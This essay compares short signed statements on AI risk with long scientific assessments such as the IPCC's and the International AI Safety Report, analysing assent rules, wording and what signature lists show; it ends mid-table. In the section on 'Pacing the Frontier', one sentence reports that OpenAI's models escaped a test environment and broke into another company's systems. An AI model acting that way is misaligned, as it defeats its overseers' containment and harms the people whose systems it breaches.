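# Short Joint Statements and Detailed Assessments: How Scientists Speak Together About Disputed Risks

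## The kinds of document and who agrees to what

Scientists sometimes want to warn governments about a danger while they still disagree about how large it is. They can do this together in two main ways. They can sign a short statement, or they can write a long review of the evidence, which someone must then summarize for ministers. A well-known document of each kind appeared in the spring of 2023.

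In March 2023 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988, released the summary for policymakers of its Sixth Assessment's synthesis report. Delegates from 195 nations had spent a week going through the text, roughly 10,000 words, line by line, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Ten weeks later the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

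To judge what a joint document about a risk is worth, a reader has to know who agreed to it and what agreeing involved. A headline could fairly report either the 22-word statement or the IPCC document as experts agreeing about a risk. But each signatory of the statement had personally endorsed a single sentence, while the delegates at the IPCC's meeting were government representatives who had not blocked a text of thousands of words.

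### Three kinds of document

A signed statement is a short text, written by one person or a small organisation, that individuals endorse by adding their names, usually without changing a word. No particular person has to agree, so a refusal cannot stop it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that leaders from Meta had not signed, but the statement went out anyway. Those who sign endorse the whole text and nothing else. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble to the 2023 statement was more than twice as long as the statement itself, but the preamble was not part of the sentence people signed.

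An assessment is a long report in which appointed experts review and weigh the published evidence on a question. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 140 assessments since the late 1970s, most of which resemble one another only loosely. Some stay close to existing research, as a 1982 report on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere did, while others add research of their own, as a large American programme on acid rain did in 1991. Depending on the assessment, the people who have to agree may be each chapter's authors, the whole panel, or the chair alone.

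The third kind is the government-approved summary, of which the IPCC's summary for policymakers is the model. Scientists draft it from an underlying assessment report, and governments must then agree to its wording. Under the procedures appended to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013), the co-chairs of its three working groups, which cover climate science, impacts and responses, are responsible for the drafting. The procedures define "approval" as detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement by governments.

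Governments "accept" the underlying chapters of an IPCC report, which is a much weaker test than the one they apply to the summary. Acceptance means that they find the material comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not gone through it line by line. Lead authors are responsible for the content, and the cover must carry the words "accepted" and "not approved in detail". Governments "adopt" the longer part of a synthesis report section by section, a level of agreement between the other two. They therefore negotiate the IPCC's summaries but not its chapters, and speaking of "the IPCC report" as one thing obscures this difference.

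Governments can still affect a chapter, though they have no say over its sentences as such. They agree the outline of a report before anyone writes it, and some have used that stage to keep out terms such as "fossil fuel", according to the social scientist Kari De Pryck in *Governmental Approval*. They also comment on a later draft of the chapters. After they approve a summary, authors may still have to alter the chapters to match it, although an IPCC fact sheet says authors may change only what consistency requires and must list the changes in writing.

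IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, also has governments approve the summary line by line and merely accept the chapters.

### Where the AI reports fit

AI now has two international assessments, and readers easily mistake both for documents that governments have agreed.

The older one is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. Governments do not negotiate its text, although the front matter could suggest that they do. The UK government holds the copyright, a British and an Indian minister contributed forewords, and the contributors' page lists more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members to an advisory panel. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report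 on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, drawn up for the first edition, the chair, Bengio, makes the final decision.

Contributing to the *International AI Safety Report* implies only limited agreement with its contents. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer, or the governments that supported it, although the chair bears "ultimate responsibility" for it. The UK government's notice on the procedures, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024), encourages contributors to work towards consensus and lets them note dissent in the text where they fail to reach it.

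The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, appointed by the Assembly but serving in a personal capacity. They must write one "summary report" a year, which is an assessment despite its name. The Assembly hears about the panel's work and can ask questions, but the resolution gives governments no power to approve the wording. The panel's first product, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), rests on "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point.

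That was a political choice, and there were other proposals. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say over who sat on it. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed an advisory council that could amend the experts' language, and if necessary approve the whole report, by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions in footnotes.

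These arrangements differ in what counts as agreeing to a document: signing it, not objecting to it, broadly supporting it, or leaving the decision to a chair. Bengio, for example, endorsed a single sentence when he signed the 2023 statement. As chair of the safety report, he is responsible for a text that need not match his opinions. As co-chair of the UN panel, he agrees with most of a text and does not have to say which parts he doesn't support.

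The table sets the main cases side by side. The page count for the safety report comes from Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

| Document | Year | Length | Who agreed | Rule of assent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | 2023 | 22 words | Individual signatories | Signing the whole text |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment, synthesis summary for policymakers | 2023 | Roughly 10,000 words | Delegates from 195 nations, in dialogue with authors | No remaining objection to any line |
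| IPCC Sixth Assessment, working group chapters | 2021–22 | Three volumes, thousands of pages | Lead authors for the content; governments for each volume as a whole | Acceptance without line-by-line discussion |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | 2026 | 220 pages | Writing team under a chair | Chair has the final decision |
| UN panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* | 2026 | About 60 pages | 40 panel members | Broad consensus |

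### Why a disputed risk makes the choice hard

The form of a document matters mainly when people disagree about the danger. A disputed risk presents several difficulties at once, and each kind of document is better suited to some of them than to others.

Because the evidence is incomplete, governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for more may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A signed statement can be published as soon as its signatories agree to it. Assessments take longer, and the slowest are those in which governments take part at every stage. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at about three, compared with one year for the UN's AI panel. The AI panel's shorter cycle allows less review.

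Experts also differ on the facts. Târziu and colleagues give the example of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment put the likely range at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Climate models and records of the distant past seemed at the time to exclude anything below 2 °C, while studies of measured temperatures suggested lower values. An assessment has room to lay out this disagreement and explain why each camp holds its view, but the drafters of a 22-word sentence have to find wording that stays true whichever camp is right.

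Scientists may also disagree about values, which evidence cannot settle. Two researchers may put the same probability on a catastrophe and still disagree about whether it deserves as much attention as nuclear war. The 2023 statement contains a "should", so signing it meant taking a side on that question. The assessments avoid such judgments by design. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013) require its reports to be neutral with respect to policy. People who disagree about what to do can therefore work on the same assessment, but governments will not learn directly from it what its authors would do in their place.

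Finally, governments have interests at stake, especially when a finding bears on an ongoing negotiation. De Pryck reports conflict in 2014 over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both touched on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want them in the summary. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects that coordination on AI will also have to bring together actors with "different interests, values, and perceptions".

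Oweke describes the resulting problem as one of balance, in which too much government involvement damages scientific credibility and complete isolation makes the findings irrelevant to governments. This seems right for assessments but fits signed statements less well, since a statement involves no governments and can still reach them. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, signed the 2023 statement, though only on his own behalf.

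### What "consensus" can mean

People use the word consensus for all of these documents, and they use it for at least three different things.

One kind of agreement is shared belief, where most of the relevant experts think that something is true. Another is shared willingness to sign, which can be narrower or wider than shared belief. The Center for AI Safety said it organized the 2023 statement because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, so by its account people already held the belief before they signed. It wanted to create common knowledge, in which people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that this is known. A missing signature is therefore hard to interpret. Meta's leaders did not sign, but they may have thought the risk small, disliked the wording, or had commercial reasons. A name on a long document can also mean less than full agreement.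 The Carnegie Endowment's paper, which has many authors, carries a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

The remaining sense of agreement, used in the IPCC's approval sessions, is absence of objection. De Pryck writes that a sentence is settled "when silence fills the room", because no delegate is still asking to speak. A delegate can stay silent without believing the sentence. After governments approved the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had the meeting record note that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. The approval still counted because the United States had not blocked the text.

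Delegates and authors can leave a point out of the text for different reasons. De Pryck distinguishes a view of consensus that narrows the text to the most robust and unanimous conclusions from one that widens it until every party finds its concerns in it. The resulting texts may look alike. When neither approach produces agreement, the IPCC's principles call for the differing views to appear in the document or in the record of the session. Lead authors have a similar duty in the chapters. According to slides on the IPCC's rules from a meeting in Athens, published by ENSSER (2025), they must record scientifically valid views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view".

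The UN panel's phrase, "broad consensus", falls somewhere between belief and non-objection, and it has already drawn criticism. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but smoothed it over instead. The critics have a point, because readers can learn from the disclaimer alone that some of the 40 members disagree with something, but not who disagrees with what.

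### Three yardsticks

Anyone comparing these documents needs more than a count of names, and three yardsticks cover most of what matters.

Agreement means how many people or governments agree to a text, how varied they are, and in what sense they agree. Forty specialists believing a finding and 195 governments not objecting to it are different kinds of agreement, and it would be a mistake to rank them on one scale.

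Precision is how much the text commits its backers to. The 2023 statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, so almost no future event could show it to be wrong. An estimate of climate sensitivity with a range and a stated likelihood is much easier to prove wrong. Precision often makes agreement harder, since someone could reject any added detail, but how much harder depends on the rule of assent. For example, a chair with the final decision can keep a precise sentence that a meeting of delegates would have struck out.

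Policy uptake is the traceable use of a document in speeches, negotiations, laws, budgets or court rulings. The IPCC's approved summaries do well by this measure. They are its most widely circulated products, and *The Politics of Approval* traces their sentences and figures into ministers' speeches, media coverage and the reports of governments and campaign groups. Campaigners have also begun to use them as evidence in climate lawsuits, according to De Pryck. But governments do not always welcome a report after approving its summary. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia were all members of the body that approved the summary of the 1.5 °C report. At the UN climate conference two months after the report, they opposed a text "welcoming" it because they were concerned that others would use it to demand stricter action.

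## Drafting a short statement and collecting signatures

Organisers of a signed statement first decide its purpose and what kind of claim to make. They then shorten the text, approach a first group of signatories, check the names and release the statement. Four prominent statements on AI between 2023 and 2026 reflected overlapping worries, but their organisers made these choices differently, and the texts range from 22 words to about 600.

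### Purpose and type of claim

The Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 statement to create common knowledge of how many experts had severe worries about AI, and did not require signatories to propose anything. A private survey might have told each researcher that most colleagues were worried, but nobody would have known whether the others had seen the result, so a researcher who feared looking eccentric would still have kept quiet. A public list of names removes that doubt, provided people can read the text at a glance and repeat it accurately.

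Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had sought something more immediate. With its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), it hoped to stop AI companies from training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, combined the two purposes. Its signatories demand a prohibition, but an introductory paragraph says the aim is to create common knowledge of how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, should that ever become necessary.

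A statement's purpose largely determines whether it makes a factual claim, a priority claim or a demand. A factual claim is about how the world is, a priority claim is about how much a problem matters, and a demand is a call for someone to act. People who reject a factual claim usually read the evidence differently. People who accept the facts but think other problems matter more will also reject a priority claim, and people who share the worry may reject a demand because they distrust the remedy or whoever would carry it out.

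People sometimes sign a demand without accepting much of the reasoning behind it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that signatories left beside their names in 2026. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

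### Why each clause costs names

A long statement can lose most of its possible signatories even if each clause is popular. Suppose 90% of the people approached accept each clause, their opinions on the clauses are independent, and they sign only if they accept every clause. Then 59% (0.9⁵) would sign a draft with five clauses, and 35% would sign one with ten.

Opinions on related clauses are rarely independent. If 90% of people accept each clause, the share who accept all five can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the same tenth of people object to every clause, and 50% if a different tenth objects to each. For ten clauses, the range is 0% to 90%. Real objections probably cluster to some extent. Someone who distrusts regulators, for example, will dislike several clauses about regulation at once, which pushes the share for five clauses above the 59% expected if opinions were independent.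 A drafter who tries to please rival camps by adding a clause for each may lose support instead, because every addition then puts off a new group.

The model also assumes that one bad clause stops someone from signing. If people tolerate one clause they dislike, the share who would sign rises from 59% to 92% for a five-clause statement and from 35% to 74% for a ten-clause one, again assuming independence. Many people do tolerate one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the 2025 statement although he would have written a different one, according to the AI blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

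People with a lot to lose from a careless phrase, such as the heads of companies, are likely to be the least tolerant of imperfect wording, and organisers often want their names most. If three particular people each have a 59% chance of accepting a text, and decide independently, all three will sign about one time in five. If each has a 90% chance, all three will sign nearly three times in four.

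The organisers of the 2023 statement gave a different reason for brevity. CJR (2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, who did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it "dilutes the message". His concern was readers' attention, but a long list could also have reduced the number of signatories. If people had an independent 90% chance of accepting each of 30 clauses, only about 4% would be willing to sign. Brevity also affects press coverage. DW could print all 22 words in its news story, so its readers saw exactly what the signatories had agreed to without relying on a reporter's summary.

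### The 2023 sentence, phrase by phrase

The first word of the Statement on AI Risk, "mitigating", leaves the remedy open. A halt to development would mitigate the risk, and so might a licensing law or more safety research inside the companies. People who favoured any of these could sign, as could executives who intended to keep building the technology. Signatories also did not have to believe the risk could be eliminated, because mitigating a risk only means reducing it.

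The signatories call for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI". The word "risk" commits them to a probability high enough to be worth some effort, but not to a number, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both agree. The phrase also gives no date. "From AI" covers several mechanisms, including systems that escape human control and people who use AI to design a pathogen.

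Far fewer people can agree to the word "extinction." The drafters could have written "serious harm" and brought in people who worry mainly about discrimination or lost jobs. They lost people who find extinction far-fetched by naming the most extreme outcome, but this was the worry that people had found hard to voice. If the drafters had removed every word that anyone might dispute, readers would have learned nothing new from the signatures.

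The drafters then wrote that this "should be a global priority". They wrote "a" rather than "the", so someone who cares just as much about the harms AI already causes can still sign. "Global" implies that one country's efforts will not be enough, without naming a treaty or an agency.

The sentence ends "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "Alongside" groups AI with other dangers without ranking them, and "such as" leaves the group open. Climate change isn't mentioned, but the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed anyway. When Fortune (2023) asked him why he would risk drawing attention away from the climate, he recalled watching the world ignore warnings about climate change 35 years earlier and hoped that the world might deal with one of these challenges in time. Governments already spend money and negotiate treaties over pandemics and nuclear weapons,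 so the comparison will probably lead readers to infer that AI needs similar treatment, although no signatory has specified any.

"Alongside" is also weaker than the headline of the press release from the organisers, the Center for AI Safety, which warned that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline is a claim about size. Someone who thought that AI belonged on the same list as nuclear war but posed a much smaller danger could in good conscience sign the statement, but not the headline.

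### A dated demand, a prohibition and a request

The pause letter is about 600 words long. Its central demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to write protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and research was to shift towards making existing systems safer. Seven more items followed, including watermarking, legal liability and public funding for safety research.

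That makes about a dozen demands. If 90% of people accepted each one, and their opinions on each were independent, about 28% would accept them all. The letter still had 31,810 signatures in August 2026. The calculation estimates the share of people who would sign, not the total, and an open web form reaches a great many people. Many signatories also tolerated points they disagreed with. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely and that some had hedged.

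The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was imprecise because the letter contained no measure of power. In its FAQs, the institute described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", but also suggested a threshold for the computation used in training as a possible test. These are different tests, since a small model with better training can outperform a larger one. The institute was defining the phrase after people had signed, and the page carried a disclaimer that the answers did not necessarily reflect signatories' views.

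It is easy to check whether labs have complied with a dated demand, but the demand also expires. The letter's six months began with its publication on 22 March 2023 and ended that September. The institute was still inviting signatures on its page almost three years later, long after companies had trained far more powerful systems, so it is hard to know what someone who signs now is asking for. An overambitious demand may also hurt people who never signed it. thezvi, who had declined to sign, was at first glad that the letter existed but came to think this was a mistake, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI.

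In 2025 the institute cut its text to 30 words. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". These conditions replace the fixed term, so the demand cannot go out of date in the same way. The drafters also dropped the list of institutions and the reference to a particular model.

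The statement itself does not define superintelligence, but the introductory paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition that only requires a system to outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at two-thirds of these tasks would be prohibited under the press release's definition but not under the introductory paragraph's.

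"Pacing the Frontier" runs to about 150 words, five times the length of the 2025 statement, but its demand is smaller. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, and do not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, attributes the letter's wide support to the distinction between developing these tools and slowing down, the choice of "pace" over "pause" or "slowdown", and the decision not to spell out how bad the outcome could be.

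Soares went through the text clause by clause and accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He objected most strongly to the opening, "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing in need of some extra care. He was less critical of "address emerging risks", but complained that it had a double meaning. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Soares suspected that the public would take the phrase to mean incidents like that, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and defended the ambiguity as necessary to get those people to sign.

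The ambiguity does little harm in a request for tools, because the same tools might help with either danger. It does more harm in a statement meant to create common knowledge, because if readers and signatories understand a phrase differently, everyone learns who signed without learning what danger the signatories fear.

### First signatories, checks and release

People the organisers approach early can often change the wording, while those approached later can only sign or decline. The staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories learned of it only when someone asked them to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters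 that the company helped to shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier". Consulting a company early makes it easier for its staff to sign, but it also lets the company influence a text about its own conduct. Once a number of people have signed, the wording is practically fixed, because the organisers would have to go back to all of them with any change.

The first names also show later signatories whom they would be joining. The 2025 launch list included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Their signatures made it hard for either side of American politics to dismiss the statement as the other's project.

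Organisers then have to verify the signatures. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Without such checks, people can maliciously add the names of others who have not signed, as happened with the pause letter when someone shared it on social media before its planned release. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of a vetting team review each published signature. It also marks some signatories as having publicly declared elsewhere that they signed.

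Anonymity lets employees sign without exposing themselves at work, but it makes signatures harder to verify, so outsiders have to trust the organisers' checks. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from the day of release, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names.

The table gives signature counts for the three texts that display a running total. The early figures for the superintelligence statement come from the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the last figure for "Pacing the Frontier" comes from Willison (2026).

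| Text | Signatures | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 31,810 | 3 August 2026 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | More than 15,000 | 22 October 2025 (day of release) |
| | Almost 65,000 | End of October 2025 |
| | 71,390 | 26 July 2026 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,134 | 28 July 2026 (day of release) |
| | 1,324 | Early August 2026 |

On these figures, the superintelligence statement collected about nine-tenths of its signatures in its first ten days, which suggests that a launch brings in far more signatures than the years a page stays open afterwards. The latest total is uncertain. The statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but eight days later another Future of Life Institute page showed 134,015 for the same statement. Growth over eight days is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two counters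 probably include different things. Neither total is comparable with those for "Pacing the Frontier", which only employees of frontier AI companies could sign.

### Agreeing on a goal before its implementation

The 2025 statement started an argument about whether people should endorse a goal before anyone has worked out how to reach it. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected as soon as it appeared. According to thezvi, who followed the exchange, Ball thought that any version concrete enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". Stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which Ball considered worse than having no prohibition.

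Ball's objection applies the clause arithmetic to leaving clauses out. Each added clause gives people another reason to refuse, but people can sign a bare goal if they can imagine one version they would accept. Suppose there are three workable ways to enforce a prohibition, and a different 30% of people would accept each. Then 90% can sign the goal, although 70% would reject whichever method was chosen.

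In thezvi's account, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of intent is useful because it lets people discover that others care, and they can work out specific plans afterwards. He also questioned whether Ball was worrying about the right implementation, and why it would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". On this view, many people in the three camps in the example above may settle for their second choice once they know that 90% share the goal. Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

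Ball and Tegmark continued the argument in a podcast debate, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that a ban would require a law defining superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 some systems would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and would program and reason about law better than anyone, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. A careless definition would ban those systems too. He also thought researchers could not find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that work, which would give it a monopoly.

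Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms society will not accept and require companies to show, before release, that their systems are unlikely to cause them. Independent experts with no money at stake would judge the evidence, as they do for medicines. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had something like that in mind. But Ball could not see what standards a regulator would set for a system that can do almost anything, as aviation regulators do for a turbine blade. He also expected established industries to use a regulator with such a wide remit to block competition from AI, for example by demanding proof that a model would not eliminate jobs.

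Tegmark's answer makes the goal look more practical, but it also supports part of Ball's complaint. People who signed a call for "a prohibition" might not have expected its chief organiser to mean licensing. Russell, who signed, said in the press release that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, read the same 30-word statement as a call to stop AI altogether.

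The phrase "broad scientific consensus" is a good test of both arguments, and it works well when applied to the present. Tegmark says most scientists in the field agree that nobody knows how to control something so much smarter than people, and Ball's case did not depend on any consensus that superintelligence would be safe. Signatories with very different thresholds in mind would therefore all conclude that the condition is not yet met. The child labour example relies on similarly clear cases, since people could agree that a six-year-old should not work in a mine without deciding whether a fifteen-year-old was a child.

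The meaning of "consensus" will matter when someone proposes to lift the prohibition. If it means shared belief, somebody has to choose which scientists count and how large a majority is "broad". Signatories might disagree sharply over whether it was enough for 70% of AI researchers in a survey to expect superintelligence to be safe. If consensus means the absence of objection, as in the IPCC's approval sessions, a single determined sceptic could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. If Tegmark's independent experts decided, a small panel could approve a system while much of the field disagreed. The consensus also has to be that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that it can be. Scientists can assess a method of control, but they have no special knowledge of whether a company under commercial pressure will use it properly.

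Ball's point about experiments is strongest here. If scientists need to build large parts of a system before they can agree that it is safe, a strict prohibition blocks the evidence needed to lift it. A looser prohibition requires approving a select group of builders, which worries Ball. Tests on weaker systems might supply some of the evidence, and thezvi argues that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Neither point establishes how much evidence would be enough.

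So Alexander and Tegmark seem right that people can agree to begin a prohibition before anyone has designed it, but these signatories have not agreed on what would end it. Ball's objection was also about how it would end. He wrote that "until proven safe" was the part that concerned him, and that he would have kept quiet if the text had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he imagined that the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. If Ball would have kept quiet, the conditions put off one of the people they might have attracted, but thezvi doubts that he would have.

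In July 2026 Ball signed "Pacing the Frontier". By then he was working at OpenAI, which had endorsed the letter, and this may have made signing easier. But his explanation, quoted by thezvi, fits his earlier objection. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI development would ever be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for "*how* we will do it".

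## Judging what a list of signatures shows

Organisers publish the names of a statement's signatories because they hope readers will see that many experts signed and conclude that experts agree. That inference depends on four premises: the signatories are experts on the question at issue, they believe the text, they are typical of the experts who did not sign, and they decided separately, so that each new name adds some evidence. Readers can learn very little about whether these premises are true from the length of the list.

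Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, accepts petitions as a tool of advocacy on ethical and social questions, but thinks nobody should use them to settle scientific ones, because large majorities of scientists have sometimes been wrong. Majorities have indeed been wrong, but knowing this doesn't help a minister who cannot evaluate the research and has to rely on expert opinion. The minister needs to know whether a list of names is a good guide to what experts think.

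### Whether signatories believe the text

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at MIT, questioned signatories of the March 2023 pause letter for *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (26%) and spoke with 21 signatories.

Many of these signatories liked the idea of a pause, but almost none had much hope of getting one when they signed, and several thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong remedy. Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to humanity's existence. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

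They all signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted regulators or the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. James Koppel, by contrast, did fear extinction and thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. The list counts his signature the same as Vardi's.

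This was a small student project, and three-quarters of the people approached did not reply. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec also describe most of their results in phrases such as "almost none", so the results can't provide percentages for the whole list. But the respondents were early signatories, whose names gave the letter much of its credibility. All of them thought AI development was too fast, but most did not fear extinction, so their signatures were good evidence for a weaker claim than the one in the letter.

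The same thing has happened in statistics, where Ioannidis describes a survey of people who had signed a call to abandon the term "statistical significance". Several had read the text only after its publication, if at all. Many disagreed with several of its points, and most had recently used research practices that it condemned. This is less likely with a 22-word statement, which hardly anyone can sign without reading, though signers may still have very different probabilities in mind.

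### Who counts as an expert

In 1998 the biochemist Arthur Robinson began collecting signatures for the Oregon Petition. Its signatories urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, and agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these gases would cause catastrophic heating. The list reached 31,487 names, and people have cited it as proof that scientists are divided.

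Anyone with a bachelor's degree in an appropriate scientific field could sign, according to the rule quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes. In *No, 30,000 scientists have not said climate change is a hoax*, the journalist Greenberg (2017) reported from the project's own figures that about 9,000 signatories had doctorates and 3,805, or 12%, had trained in fields directly related to the Earth's physical environment. The project's breakdown lists 39 in climatology, about one signatory in 800. Identity checks were also weak at first, and pranksters briefly got the names of Charles Darwin and one of the Spice Girls onto the list.

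When the list was shorter, journalists at Scientific American took a random sample of 30 from the roughly 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science. They were able to identify 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only three of those had relevant expertise, and the other eight had signed after an informal look at the question. Six would not sign again, three did not remember the petition, five never answered and one had died. The journalists made a rough extrapolation that the list included about 200 climate researchers who supported the petition, a respectable number of dissenters but far fewer than 31,000.

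The petition also drew on the authority of the US National Academy of Sciences. It came with a letter from a former Academy president and a manuscript laid out almost exactly like an article in the Academy's journal. The Academy's governing council disowned both in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998). This reply was also a short signed statement, but it was more informative because it listed all 17 council members and marked the one who had abstained and the one who had been unable to take part. Readers could therefore see who had the chance to agree but did not.

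The small share of eligible Americans who signed the petition is weaker evidence against it than many critics suggest. The website Skeptical Science puts the number of Americans with a qualifying degree at about 10.6 million, of whom only 0.3% signed. Most of the others probably never saw the petition, and not signing it does not mean they disagreed. The same calculation would make almost any statement look like a fringe view, including the ones these critics support.

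It is more useful to ask who has worked on the question. William Anderegg and his colleagues ranked climate researchers by how much they had published on the subject. Scientific American reported that 2.5% of the 200 most prolific, or five people, were unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused warming. Anderegg's team took its names from lists of IPCC report authors and signatories of public statements, so this was not a random sample of the field either. But the ranking did measure expertise in the subject under dispute.

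### Rival statements on COVID-19

It is fairly clear which specialists to ask about climate change. It was much less clear whom to ask about the Covid-19 pandemic in October 2020, when two groups of scientists published opposing strategies. The Great Barrington Declaration called for "focused protection" of vulnerable people and criticized lockdowns. The John Snow Memorandum expressed doubt that anyone could shield the vulnerable this way, and called for governments to control the spread of the virus until vaccines arrived.

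Early on, more than 12,000 medical and public health scientists had signed the declaration, and 6,900 scientists, researchers and healthcare professionals had signed the memorandum, according to Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* The declaration's opponents nevertheless described it as a fringe position. Ioannidis tested that description in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* by comparing the original signatories of each text. He counted signatories as "top-cited" if they were in roughly the top 2% of their field by an index of citations.

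| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
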